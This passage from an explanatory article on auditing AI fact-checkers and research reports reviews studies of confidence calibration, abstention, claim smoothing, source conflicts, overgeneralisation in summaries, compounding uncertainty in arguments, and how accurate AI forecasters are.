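2. Ask the model to explain the claim on the assumption that it is true, then on the assumption that it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and less contradiction means higher consistency.
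3. Combine certainty and consistency into one score.

The second step relies on the idea that it is hard to get a model to change its answer when it knows the facts. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital is Canberra should mention Canberra under either assumption. But a model with a firm misconception would be just as consistent.

On three fact-checking datasets, PCC was better calibrated than asking the model for a confidence score. Calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, and from 0.39 to 0.21 for GPT-4o mini on HoVER, whose claims require combining several facts. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors are too large to take the scores at face value.

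The certainty formula also has an odd exception that sets certainty to its maximum of 1 if the two most probable tokens mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives 30% to "True", 25% to "true", 24% to "False" and 21% to "false". The totals are nearly even, at 55% for true and 45% for false, but the formula gives a certainty of 1.

PCC also measures what the model knows before it searches. Wang and colleagues sensibly use the score to decide whether to search and how, but their calibration results don't apply to a verdict based on retrieved evidence. And many commercial systems don't give users access to token probabilities.

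#### Training a separate calibrator

The last method trains a small program, called a calibrator, to turn several signals into a probability. In *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, September 2026), a model produces a set of candidate verdicts for each claim. The calibrator then uses the token probabilities, the share of candidates that agree, the length of the explanation and a second model's rating of how well the evidence fits. Dixit and Pandey trained it on 10,000 labelled examples from VitaminC, a dataset built from edits to Wikipedia.

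With a small model of eight billion parameters, the full system had an accuracy of 84.7% and a Brier score of 0.083 on FEVER. Removing the calibrator raised the Brier score to 0.161, but the same model without any of the system's additions scored 0.095. The calibrator may therefore have mostly corrected errors that other parts of the system had introduced into the confidence scores.

The reported results on VitaminC itself are inconsistent with each other. The paper gives an accuracy of 99.78%, a calibration error of 0.0077 and a Brier score of 0.073. The first two figures imply an average confidence of at least 99%. With that confidence and so few errors, the Brier score could be at most about 0.012.

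Even if the FEVER figures are right, they come from a small model trained and tested on Wikipedia-style claims. Few teams that audit strategy papers have 10,000 labelled examples from similar papers.

### Why stated scores bunch near the top

Of the 50 confidence scores in the opening view of the Longterm Wiki's table, 44 are 90% or higher, and 22 are exactly 95%. These scores may be appropriate, because checking a paper's title against the record is easy, and a checker that gets 19 out of 20 such rows right should give each a score of 95%. But models often give the same high scores when the task is hard.

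In *DualStake* (September 2026), Xu, Liang and colleagues looked at the probabilities inside a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it wrote its confidence in an answer. The model gave 57% to the digit 9 and 35% to the digit 1, presumably as the start of "10", whether the answer was right or wrong.

Training can encourage overconfidence. If it rewards correct answers but not accurate confidence scores, it gives the model no incentive to lower its score when an answer is uncertain. Training a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way raised its average accuracy on eight sets of short questions from 14% to 37%. Its calibration error was still 0.518, which implies that its average confidence score was nearly 90%.

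DualStake changes the reward. The model states its confidence twice, once after its last search and again after it has answered, and each score works like a bet:

reward = (2q − 1) × c

where q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. High confidence earns more when the answer is right and costs more when it is wrong. The table compares this with temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales the scores after training:

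| Qwen2.5-7B | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer correctly | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| With DualStake | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Temperature scaling corrected most of the calibration error but left the ranking barely better than chance. DualStake improved both, though the shape of its reward probably limits its calibration. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects to earn 0.2 × c, where c is its confidence score, so it does best by giving the highest score available. The Brier score would instead reward it for saying 60%. Xu and colleagues count any score above 0.9 as 0.9 and any below 0.1 as 0.1, but the reward still favors scores at the two extremes.

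Before any calibration training, the score the models gave after searching was also better calibrated than the one they gave after answering. An audit could easily copy this by asking how strong the evidence is before asking for a verdict. The benefit is uncertain, because the study used only models with four to seven billion parameters, short questions and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Larger models don't always bunch their scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the answers were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of scores, and several models went down to 25% on the unknowable questions. The prompt may have helped, because it defined 25 as a random guess among four options.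 An ordinary audit prompt doesn't define low scores this way.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173), so its lower score shows that it could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

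### Frontier models with documents to search

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from an audit. The test by Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, is closer. In September, he gave models from six companies a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. Most of the questions required combining facts from several documents. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other they were buried among irrelevant ones. These are the buried results for two of the models:

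| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

Calculated from these bands, the calibration error was about 0.10 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. With only the relevant documents, it was about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's scores are almost useless for deciding what to recheck, because 22 of its 26 wrong answers are in the top band, along with nearly all of its right ones. Fable 5's scores are more useful. An answer it scored at 80–89 was about three times as likely to be wrong as one it scored at 90 or above.

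The true gaps are probably smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as a date written in a different style. Across all six companies' models, 72% of wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. The bands are also less reliable than they look, because three attempts at the same question aren't independent, and 26 answers may come from only nine or ten questions. Newer versions of both models have since come out.

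### Recalibrating and abstaining

A team can correct a checker's confidence scores if it has already marked a set of the checker's verdicts right or wrong. Temperature scaling converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another before converting back. The team chooses the constants to fit the marked verdicts.

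Given only the relevant documents, for example, GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. A T of about 2.65 turns 98.5% into 83%, and would turn 90% into 70%. Every score falls but the order stays the same, so recalibration can't fix a checker that ranks badly.

Abstention depends on ranking. The checker, or the person running it, withholds verdicts that score below some threshold, and two numbers describe the result:

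coverage = verdicts given / all claims

selective accuracy = right verdicts / verdicts given

In the invented example with three bands, withholding the 60% band leaves 85 of the 100 verdicts, 69 of them right. Selective accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, and coverage falls to 85%. Withholding the 80% band as well raises selective accuracy to 85% but cuts coverage to 60%. A threshold doesn't help the checker that gives every claim 75%, because it withholds either all the verdicts or none.

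*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested abstention in July with GPT-5.4 on 95 claims. The system could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 claims and got 97.8% of them right. The same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain got 97.9% of all 95 right. Both versions made two mistakes, so abstaining left six claims without a verdict and did not reduce the total number of errors.

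The benchmark was too easy to test abstention fairly. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 claims right without any tools, which left few mistakes to avoid. Five of the six abstentions involved evidence from ordinary web pages, news or forums, so the system may have abstained because its sources were weak, as the paper suggests. But most of the other claims had the same kind of evidence. The system also had a higher calibration error than plain search (0.051 against 0.010), partly because the scoring counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer.

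### From trivia to contested research claims

A score that is calibrated on one kind of material can be badly miscalibrated on another. In the study by Sánchez, GPT-5.6-sol also took a chart-reading quiz. Its average confidence was 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated. On the documents, it gave nearly the same confidence but was right 83% of the time. The temperature that corrects its scores on the documents would lower its average confidence on the charts to about 81%, 16 points below its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, was overconfident by more than 13 points on the same chart quiz.

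Calibration can also fail when the checker works as before, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms in a report with fewer unsupported claims. A team that calibrated DeepFact-Eval on reports with 27% of claims unsupported would assign each flag a 78% chance of being right, but in a new report with 5% unsupported, only 34% of the flags would be right. To correct for this, the team would need to know roughly what share of the new report's claims are unsupported, which is much of what it wanted the audit to find out.

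Widely shared mistakes are another danger, perhaps the most relevant one for research. Abbasli and colleagues tested their claim-scoring method on ordinary trivia and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For GPT-4o, the calibration error rose from 0.006 on trivia to 0.412 on TruthfulQA. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trivia score used agreement between runs and the TruthfulQA score used the model's assessment of its own claims. But the error also rose sharply for all three small open models, and fell only for DeepSeek-R1. A model that has learned a popular mistake will tend to repeat it confidently in every run. In a young field such as AI strategy, a popular but untested assumption could have the same effect.

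All of these corrections need an answer key, and contested claims often lack one. Yuan and colleagues describe this problem for open-ended research reports and address it by breaking the work into smaller questions that do have answers. This helps with the parts that a source can settle. But people who dispute a claim such as "oversight gets harder as models become more capable" often disagree about what would count as evidence, and even well-calibrated answers to all the smaller questions would not resolve that disagreement. Experts could label such claims, but when they disagree, a calibrator trained on their labels learns to predict what those particular experts think.

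## Combining the results into a summary

An audit's summary can mislead even if every row of its table is right. Suppose a report claims that AI coding tools save programmers time, and an audit of its evidence has four rows. Three rows cite small studies in which beginners worked faster with the tools, and one cites a large study in which experts did not. All four rows match their sources, so a score of 100% would be accurate. But the summary "the evidence shows that AI tools save programmers time" would be misleading, because it omits the result for experts.

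### What a headline percentage leaves out

The dashboard of the Longterm Wiki gives an accuracy rate of 98%, using this formula:

accuracy rate = confirmed / (confirmed + wrong + outdated)

With 7,562 confirmed records, 141 contradicted and 28 outdated, that comes to 97.8%. The formula omits 2,508 of the 10,239 records, nearly a quarter. The checker couldn't verify 1,314 of these, in 265 cases because of a dead link, and the other 1,194 must be the ones marked "partial". The result depends heavily on how they are treated:

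| Treatment of partial and unverifiable records | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count both as correct | 10,070 / 10,239 | 98.3% |
| Leave out both (the published rate) | 7,562 / 7,731 | 97.8% |
| Count partial as wrong, leave out unverifiable | 7,562 / 8,925 | 84.7% |
| Count only confirmed records as correct | 7,562 / 10,239 | 73.9% |

The published rate is therefore close to the best possible case. Leaving out the unverifiable records is defensible, because a dead link doesn't make a claim false, but it's harder to defend leaving out the partial ones, which the dashboard counts among the records with issues. The better figure for how much of the wiki has passed a check is 74%.

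The rate can also rise without the wiki getting better. An earlier version of the dashboard, with checks dated March 26, 2026, had a rate of 95%. By the end of April, contradicted records had fallen from 384 to 141, but confirmed records had also fallen, from 8,618 to 7,562, and dead links had risen from 38 to 265. The wiki's editors may have corrected bad records, deleted them or changed how the checker labels them, and the totals don't show which. Relabelling all 141 contradicted records as "partial" would raise the rate to 99.6% without correcting any of them.

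### Smoothing

A written summary can mislead even if nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines smoothing, which is stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the mixed evidence behind it allows. Smoothing is hard to catch because some of the evidence does support at least part of the claim, so a checker that looks for a supporting source will find one. The study covered research reports, not audit summaries, but both compress many sources into a few conclusions.

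Their method has four main steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight of them, and keeps every hedge and condition. This is nearly the opposite of splitting a text into atomic facts.
2. A support agent reads every document the report cites, looking for passages that favour the claim. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for passages that contradict or limit it, or that show a rival approach working.
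3. The system groups the passages by aspect, meaning the part of the claim they bear on, so that evidence for and against the same point ends up together.
4. A judge, GPT-5, reads the claim and the grouped evidence and finds the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

That change determines the score:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
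| 3 | Change the claim's scope, comparison or level of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim materially smoothed at 3 or above and severely smoothed at 4 or above.

One example is a report's forecast that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The support agent found 61 relevant passages and the skeptic agent found 77, so a simple count would go against the forecast. But many of the objections were about settings where the method works badly or where something else works just as well, and a method can be mainstream without being the best choice everywhere. The judge gave the forecast a 2, and it needed only a caveat that the method depends on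 having a reliable way to check answers.

#### Results for seven systems

The study tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. Each range below runs from a system's lowest result to its highest across the four sets. The last column covers only the largest set and gives the share of cited pages that each system opened while writing.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
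|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7–13% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Even the best result in the table means that nearly a quarter of the main conclusions needed a real change.

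Gemini also cited the most documents, 39 per report on the largest set compared with about nine for Luna, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find objections. This probably doesn't explain much of Gemini's result. Among reports by the same system, those with more citations were hardly more smoothed, and QUEST smoothed most of its claims with only about ten documents per report. However, a report that cites only sources that agree with it can get a perfect score, and DeepTRACE found that deep research systems often give one-sided answers to debate questions.

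One common kind of smoothing, especially relevant to audits, is treating evidence for separate claims as evidence for their combination. For example, a report claimed that using three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run together would ensure that enormous models stay fast. The cited documents showed that each technique can reduce costs in some settings, but none tested all three at once, and each technique adds overheads of its own. An audit with one row per technique would mark all three rows "supported" without checking the claim about their combined effect.

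Other smoothed claims generalized from a single experiment or used words such as "definitively" that the evidence didn't justify. Smoothing was also more pronounced when the question was which of two approaches was more promising, because a system that has to choose one tends to leave out the other's good results. Asking an audit system whether a report is "right overall" may lead to the same mistake.

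#### Whether reading the sources helps

Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, perhaps 90 words. A snippet that short will often include a paper's main result but omit its limitations.

Sonnet 5 opened only 34 of 1,458 pages, but this figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. The count covers only full-page downloads, and how much text Sonnet received from the search itself is unknown. QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages but still smoothed heavily, possibly because a separate model read each page and passed on only an extract chosen to fit what QUEST was looking for.

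To test whether reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write reports on 61 questions under four conditions. In two of them, the model received the full text of the documents its original report had cited, with web search turned off. In two, the prompt included instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into something stronger and avoid conclusive wording. The table gives the share of claims that were materially smoothed:

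| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two together reduced smoothing by more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen, and it may not mention one it has seen unless asked.

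The instructions closely match the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement may be in wording that scores well, but wording doesn't account for all of it. In one case, Sonnet or Luna's original report advised that protection for an AI model's older knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", while the new version listed freezing as one of several workable options. The paper describes the central takeaway as unchanged, but a reader choosing a method would surely notice the difference.

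When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only the passages that the two agents had collected, the reports' scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points out of 100. Revising with the full documents raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and took about ten times as much text for Luna and five times as much for Sonnet. An audit that keeps its quotations for and against each claim therefore gives the summary's writer much of what they need.

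#### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had produced them. One of them confirmed 62% of the judge's flags for material smoothing. The judge gave exactly the same score as this researcher 56% of the time, and the two researchers matched each other 58% of the time, so the judge did almost as well as a second person. But the percentages for each system are rough. If 62% of flags were right for every system, the confirmed share on the largest question set would be about 18% for Luna and 58% for Gemini. The true shares could be higher, because people would also flag some claims that the judge passed.

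The judge may also exaggerate the differences between systems. On the 73 claims, the researcher's average score was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, a gap of 0.75. The judge's averages were 1.71 and 3.04, a gap of 1.33. The judge, GPT-5, is an OpenAI model. It was more lenient than the researcher on Luna, which is also from OpenAI, and harsher on the two systems from other companies. With only about 24 claims per system, this could be chance. Two other AI judges gave all three systems much higher scores but put them in the same order. None of the 73 claims came from Claude, so the gap between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's is based only on GPT-5's scores.

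### Counting the sources that disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, use a simpler method that keeps disagreements visible. They split a text into atomic claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In their example, a response has six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so FActScore would rate it 100%. But four of the six also have a document against them, so 67% of its claims are in conflict. A second score measures how lopsided the disagreement is:

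contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

If four documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the ratio is 0.2. However, all documents count equally, even if some are unreliable or copied from one another.

Liu and colleagues gave models a list of the conflicts and asked them to answer again. This corrected far more answers than it spoiled, but one of the spoiled answers shows the danger of counting sources. A model had correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned. It switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal.

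Liu and colleagues also asked three models to write short reports from conflicting documents. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were in conflict under every prompt, even with detailed instructions to hedge and report disagreements. This seems to contradict the smoothing study, where documents and instructions together worked well. Splitting the reports into atomic claims probably explains part of the difference. "One study found time savings, but another found none" is balanced, but splitting it produces two claims that can each count as in conflict. Liu and colleagues suspect this too. They also used smaller models.

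Labelling each document separately is an easy way for an audit to find the rows where sources disagree. A checker should keep the summary's sentences whole when judging whether it handles the disagreement fairly.

### Overgeneralising from a single source

A summary can overstate its findings even when it covers only one source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It checked for three changes: dropping the number or group that a result applied to, changing a finding from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were presumably on other treatment. One model's summary described the drug as an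 effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

The three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The odds that an AI summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times the odds for an expert-written summary of the same medical article. The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, but a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. If 25% of expert summaries had contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 62% of AI summaries did, which is about two and a half times as many.

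Some of these changes are harmless. For example, a finding about coffee and heartbeats probably still holds in the present tense. But putting METR's seven-month doubling time in the present tense makes an old average sound current.

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. A prompt telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%. The instructions in the smoothing study may have worked better because they named specific mistakes to avoid, although the models were also newer. Claude models were the most faithful in 2025, with no significant difference from the original texts, but in the smoothing study they did clearly worse than OpenAI's. An old test on one kind of summary is therefore a poor guide to which model to use for another kind.

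### Comparing AI conclusions with expert reviews

Cochrane publishes expert reviews that weigh many medical studies and state an overall conclusion, which gives researchers an approximate answer key for testing how well AI combines evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on the studies behind 100 of these reviews. The models had to classify a treatment's effect on an outcome as an increase, a decrease, no difference, uncertain or lacking sufficient data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts on 62% of 284 questions. All the models were weakest when the experts' answer was "uncertain".

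DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the experts' answer, and 41% when none did. This contrast is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged where each study pointed, so the second group consists of questions it got wrong from every study read alone. But auditors also face questions where no single study points to the right answer. For example, five weak studies may each report a benefit, so that no row of the table contains the word "uncertain", even though that is the right summary.

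These models are old, but a newer and harder test also had poor results. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and deep research agents, which had to find the evidence themselves while a filter blocked the Cochrane reviews. The best F1 score was 0.337. A true statement counted as unsupported if the review didn't contain it, so this score doesn't mean that two thirds of the statements were false. The medical experts who checked the scoring also agreed with each other only 69% of the time on whether a statement was supported. But even consumer products that could find the reviews online scored just 0.361 to 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted the reviews.

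### Why an average hides the argument

An average treats all rows as interchangeable, but the steps of an argument are not. Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 90% chance of being true. The average is 90%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

or 59%. The average alone can't provide this number. Four certain steps and one coin flip also average 90%, but the chance that all five are true is then 50%.

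The structure of the argument matters as much. If ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, form a single chain, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they form two separate five-step arguments for the same conclusion, at least one argument holds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9⁵)², or 83%. An audit table would look the same in both cases. The 35% also isn't the probability of the conclusion, which could be true even if the chain fails.

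Steps in real arguments are rarely independent. With five steps at 90% each, the chance that all are true can be anywhere between 50% and 90%. It is 90% if they are always true or false together, and 50% if no two are ever false at once, so that five separate 10% risks add up. A shared source pushes it upwards. Suppose all five steps rely on one dataset, which has a 90% chance of being sound. Each step has a 98% chance of being true if the dataset is sound and an 18% chance if it isn't. Each step is still 90% likely overall:

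0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90

but the chance that all five are true is now

0.9 × 0.98⁵ + 0.1 × 0.18⁵ = 0.81

More than half of the remaining risk comes from the dataset, so checking it is more useful than checking any single step. Steps that conflict with each other have the opposite effect. If one step requires fast AI progress and another requires regulators to keep up, evidence for the first is often evidence against the second.

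If each 90% is the chance that a step is true given that all the earlier steps are true, multiplying them gives exactly 59%, even if the steps depend on each other. But an audit that checks each row separately doesn't produce these conditional probabilities.

An audit's own mistakes compound in the same way. By the earlier estimate, 7.6% of the claims that DeepFact-Eval passes in a poor report are unsupported, and 1.2% in a careful one. If a conclusion depends on five claims that all passed, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are supported is 67% for the poor report and 94% for the careful one.

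When an argument needs every step to be true, one failed step can outweigh support for all the others. If an argument depends on five independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, it has a 59% chance of holding. If new evidence cuts one step to 10%, that chance falls to about 7%, and proving the other four beyond doubt would raise it only to 10%. Adding 95 correct background facts to the table would not strengthen the argument, but 99 of the 100 rows would then be supported. A summary that opens with "99% supported" would obscure the failed step, which is the result the reader most needs to see.

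## Auditing forecasts and strategic arguments

Most of the studies described so far tested claims that a document could settle. Papers on AI strategy contain many of these, but their conclusions usually depend on other kinds of claim too, and "supported" means something different for each kind. Imagine a paper arguing that governments should license the training of large AI models. Its claims might include these:

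| Kind of claim | Example | What "supported" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | A company published a safety framework in 2025 | A reliable record shows that it did |
| Measurement | The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours | Someone got this figure with a known method on a known date |
| Report of opinion | Experts give rapid AI progress a 23% chance | The experts answered that question with that number |
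| Causal claim | Licensing would reduce the risk of a serious accident | Evidence that can separate cause from coincidence favours it |
| Prediction | Models will reach a time horizon of one working month by late 2027 | The inputs are right and the forecast follows from them |
| Value judgement | Greater safety is worth a two-year delay | Only that the facts behind the judgement are right |

Audits work best on claims about past facts. They work nearly as well on measurements if the row includes the method and date. The 27-hour figure, for example, is METR's highest for a public model in November 2026, and it depends on METR's choice of tasks and a 50% success rate.

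Causal claims are riskier to audit because a checker can easily mistake repetition for evidence. Many alignment papers include some version of "oversight gets harder as models become more capable", often as a premise. A checker that finds five such papers may mark the claim "supported", although none of them tested it. An experiment in which a weak model supervises a stronger one would provide evidence, but only about that form of oversight. It might reveal little about how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning or testing it before release. The right verdict is usually "inconclusive", with a note of which version of the claim each study tested. A reader may still find the claim convincing if there is a good argument for it.

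An audit can check the facts behind a value judgement, such as the consequences of a delay, and point out where a paper presents a value as a finding, but it can't mark the judgement itself true or false. For example, "Governments must act before 2028" depends on both the evidence and how much risk the writer is willing to accept, though it reads like a conclusion from evidence alone.

### Checking a prediction before its date

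Nobody can score a prediction until the outcome is known, and even then one outcome is weak evidence. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of top human and AI forecasters who put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 at 5%. AI did solve one. If another forecaster had said 30%, the result would favour her forecast by a factor of six (0.30 / 0.05). That is a substantial difference, but events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so an audit shouldn't simply mark the 5% forecast "false".

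Before a forecast's date arrives, an audit can check its inputs, its reasoning, and whether it is consistent with the author's other forecasts. Checking consistency requires no sources. If a paper gives automated AI research a 40% chance by 2029 and a 35% chance by 2030, at least one number is wrong, because anything that happens by 2029 has also happened by 2030.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, measured how far the forecasts of nine AI agents would have to move to become consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question and was also the most accurate. Nine agents is a small sample, and a consistency check can't detect forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction. But the check requires few resources, and it works as well for forecasts about 2040 as for those about next month.

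### One outdated row, twice the wait

Suppose the imaginary paper predicts when AI models will reach a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). If the current horizon is H and the doubling time is T, the wait is

T × log₂(167 / H)

The horizon has to double 2.63 times from 27 hours. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 9.5 months, until about September 2027. At the older doubling time of seven months, it takes 18.4 months, until about June 2028. An audit could mark either doubling time "supported", since METR published both, but using the outdated one nearly doubles the forecast wait.

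The starting point is uncertain as well. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could have shifted METR's earlier horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27 hours has the same margin, the waits are:

| True horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |
| 27 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
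| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |

At the current rate, this large measurement error changes the wait by only four or five months, while using the old doubling time adds nine months. A researcher with time to recheck only one number should therefore choose the doubling time.

The calculation also assumes that the trend will continue. No source can confirm this, so it needs its own row, labelled as a prediction. Someone who expects growth in computing power to slow could reasonably choose a doubling time longer than 3.6 months, but should give that reason.

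### How accurate AI forecasters are

An audit can also ask an AI forecaster for its own probability and flag large differences from the author's. The usefulness of these flags depends on the forecaster's accuracy, which has improved a great deal in the past year.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. This means the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, not that the systems were shown to be equally accurate.

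The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline has not been updated while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair and FRI lists the same caveat. FRI planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

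Another objection matters more for strategy research. AI forecasters may score well by copying market prices, which rarely exist for claims in alignment papers. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they received, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Similarly, on an April leaderboard in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 overall with the crowd's forecast in its prompt but no search or tools, while the best AI system scored 67.9.

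The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. Its head-to-head score is based on the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 on a yes/no question means the bots gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The team of top bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a gap of only −1.25 over 99 shared questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of −0.26, which was also not statistically significant.

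The best bots are therefore close to a team of professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. Ordinary bots are much worse. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, the score fell to −12.08. Individual professionals also held the top four places in the summer ranking that included both people and bots. An audit tool with a simple forecasting prompt may perform more like an average bot than the winners.

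For calibration, the best evidence is from BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, describe how they built it at FutureSearch and tested four agents. They split each agent's Brier score into calibration, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and refinement, which measures how well the agent separates events that happen from events that don't. The formula is

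Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration − refinement

where b is the share of questions that resolved "yes". That share was 27.3%, so a forecaster who gave 27.3% to every question would score about 0.198. The last column below is the square root of the calibration figure, which gives a typical gap in percentage points:

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
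| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 5 points |

Grok had the best calibration and the worst overall accuracy, because it stayed closer to the base rate. These gaps are much smaller than most of the calibration errors found in document checking. Newer models do better on BTF-3, a later version of the benchmark, where FutureSearch reports scores of 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.135 for GPT-6 Astra. BTF-3 uses different questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

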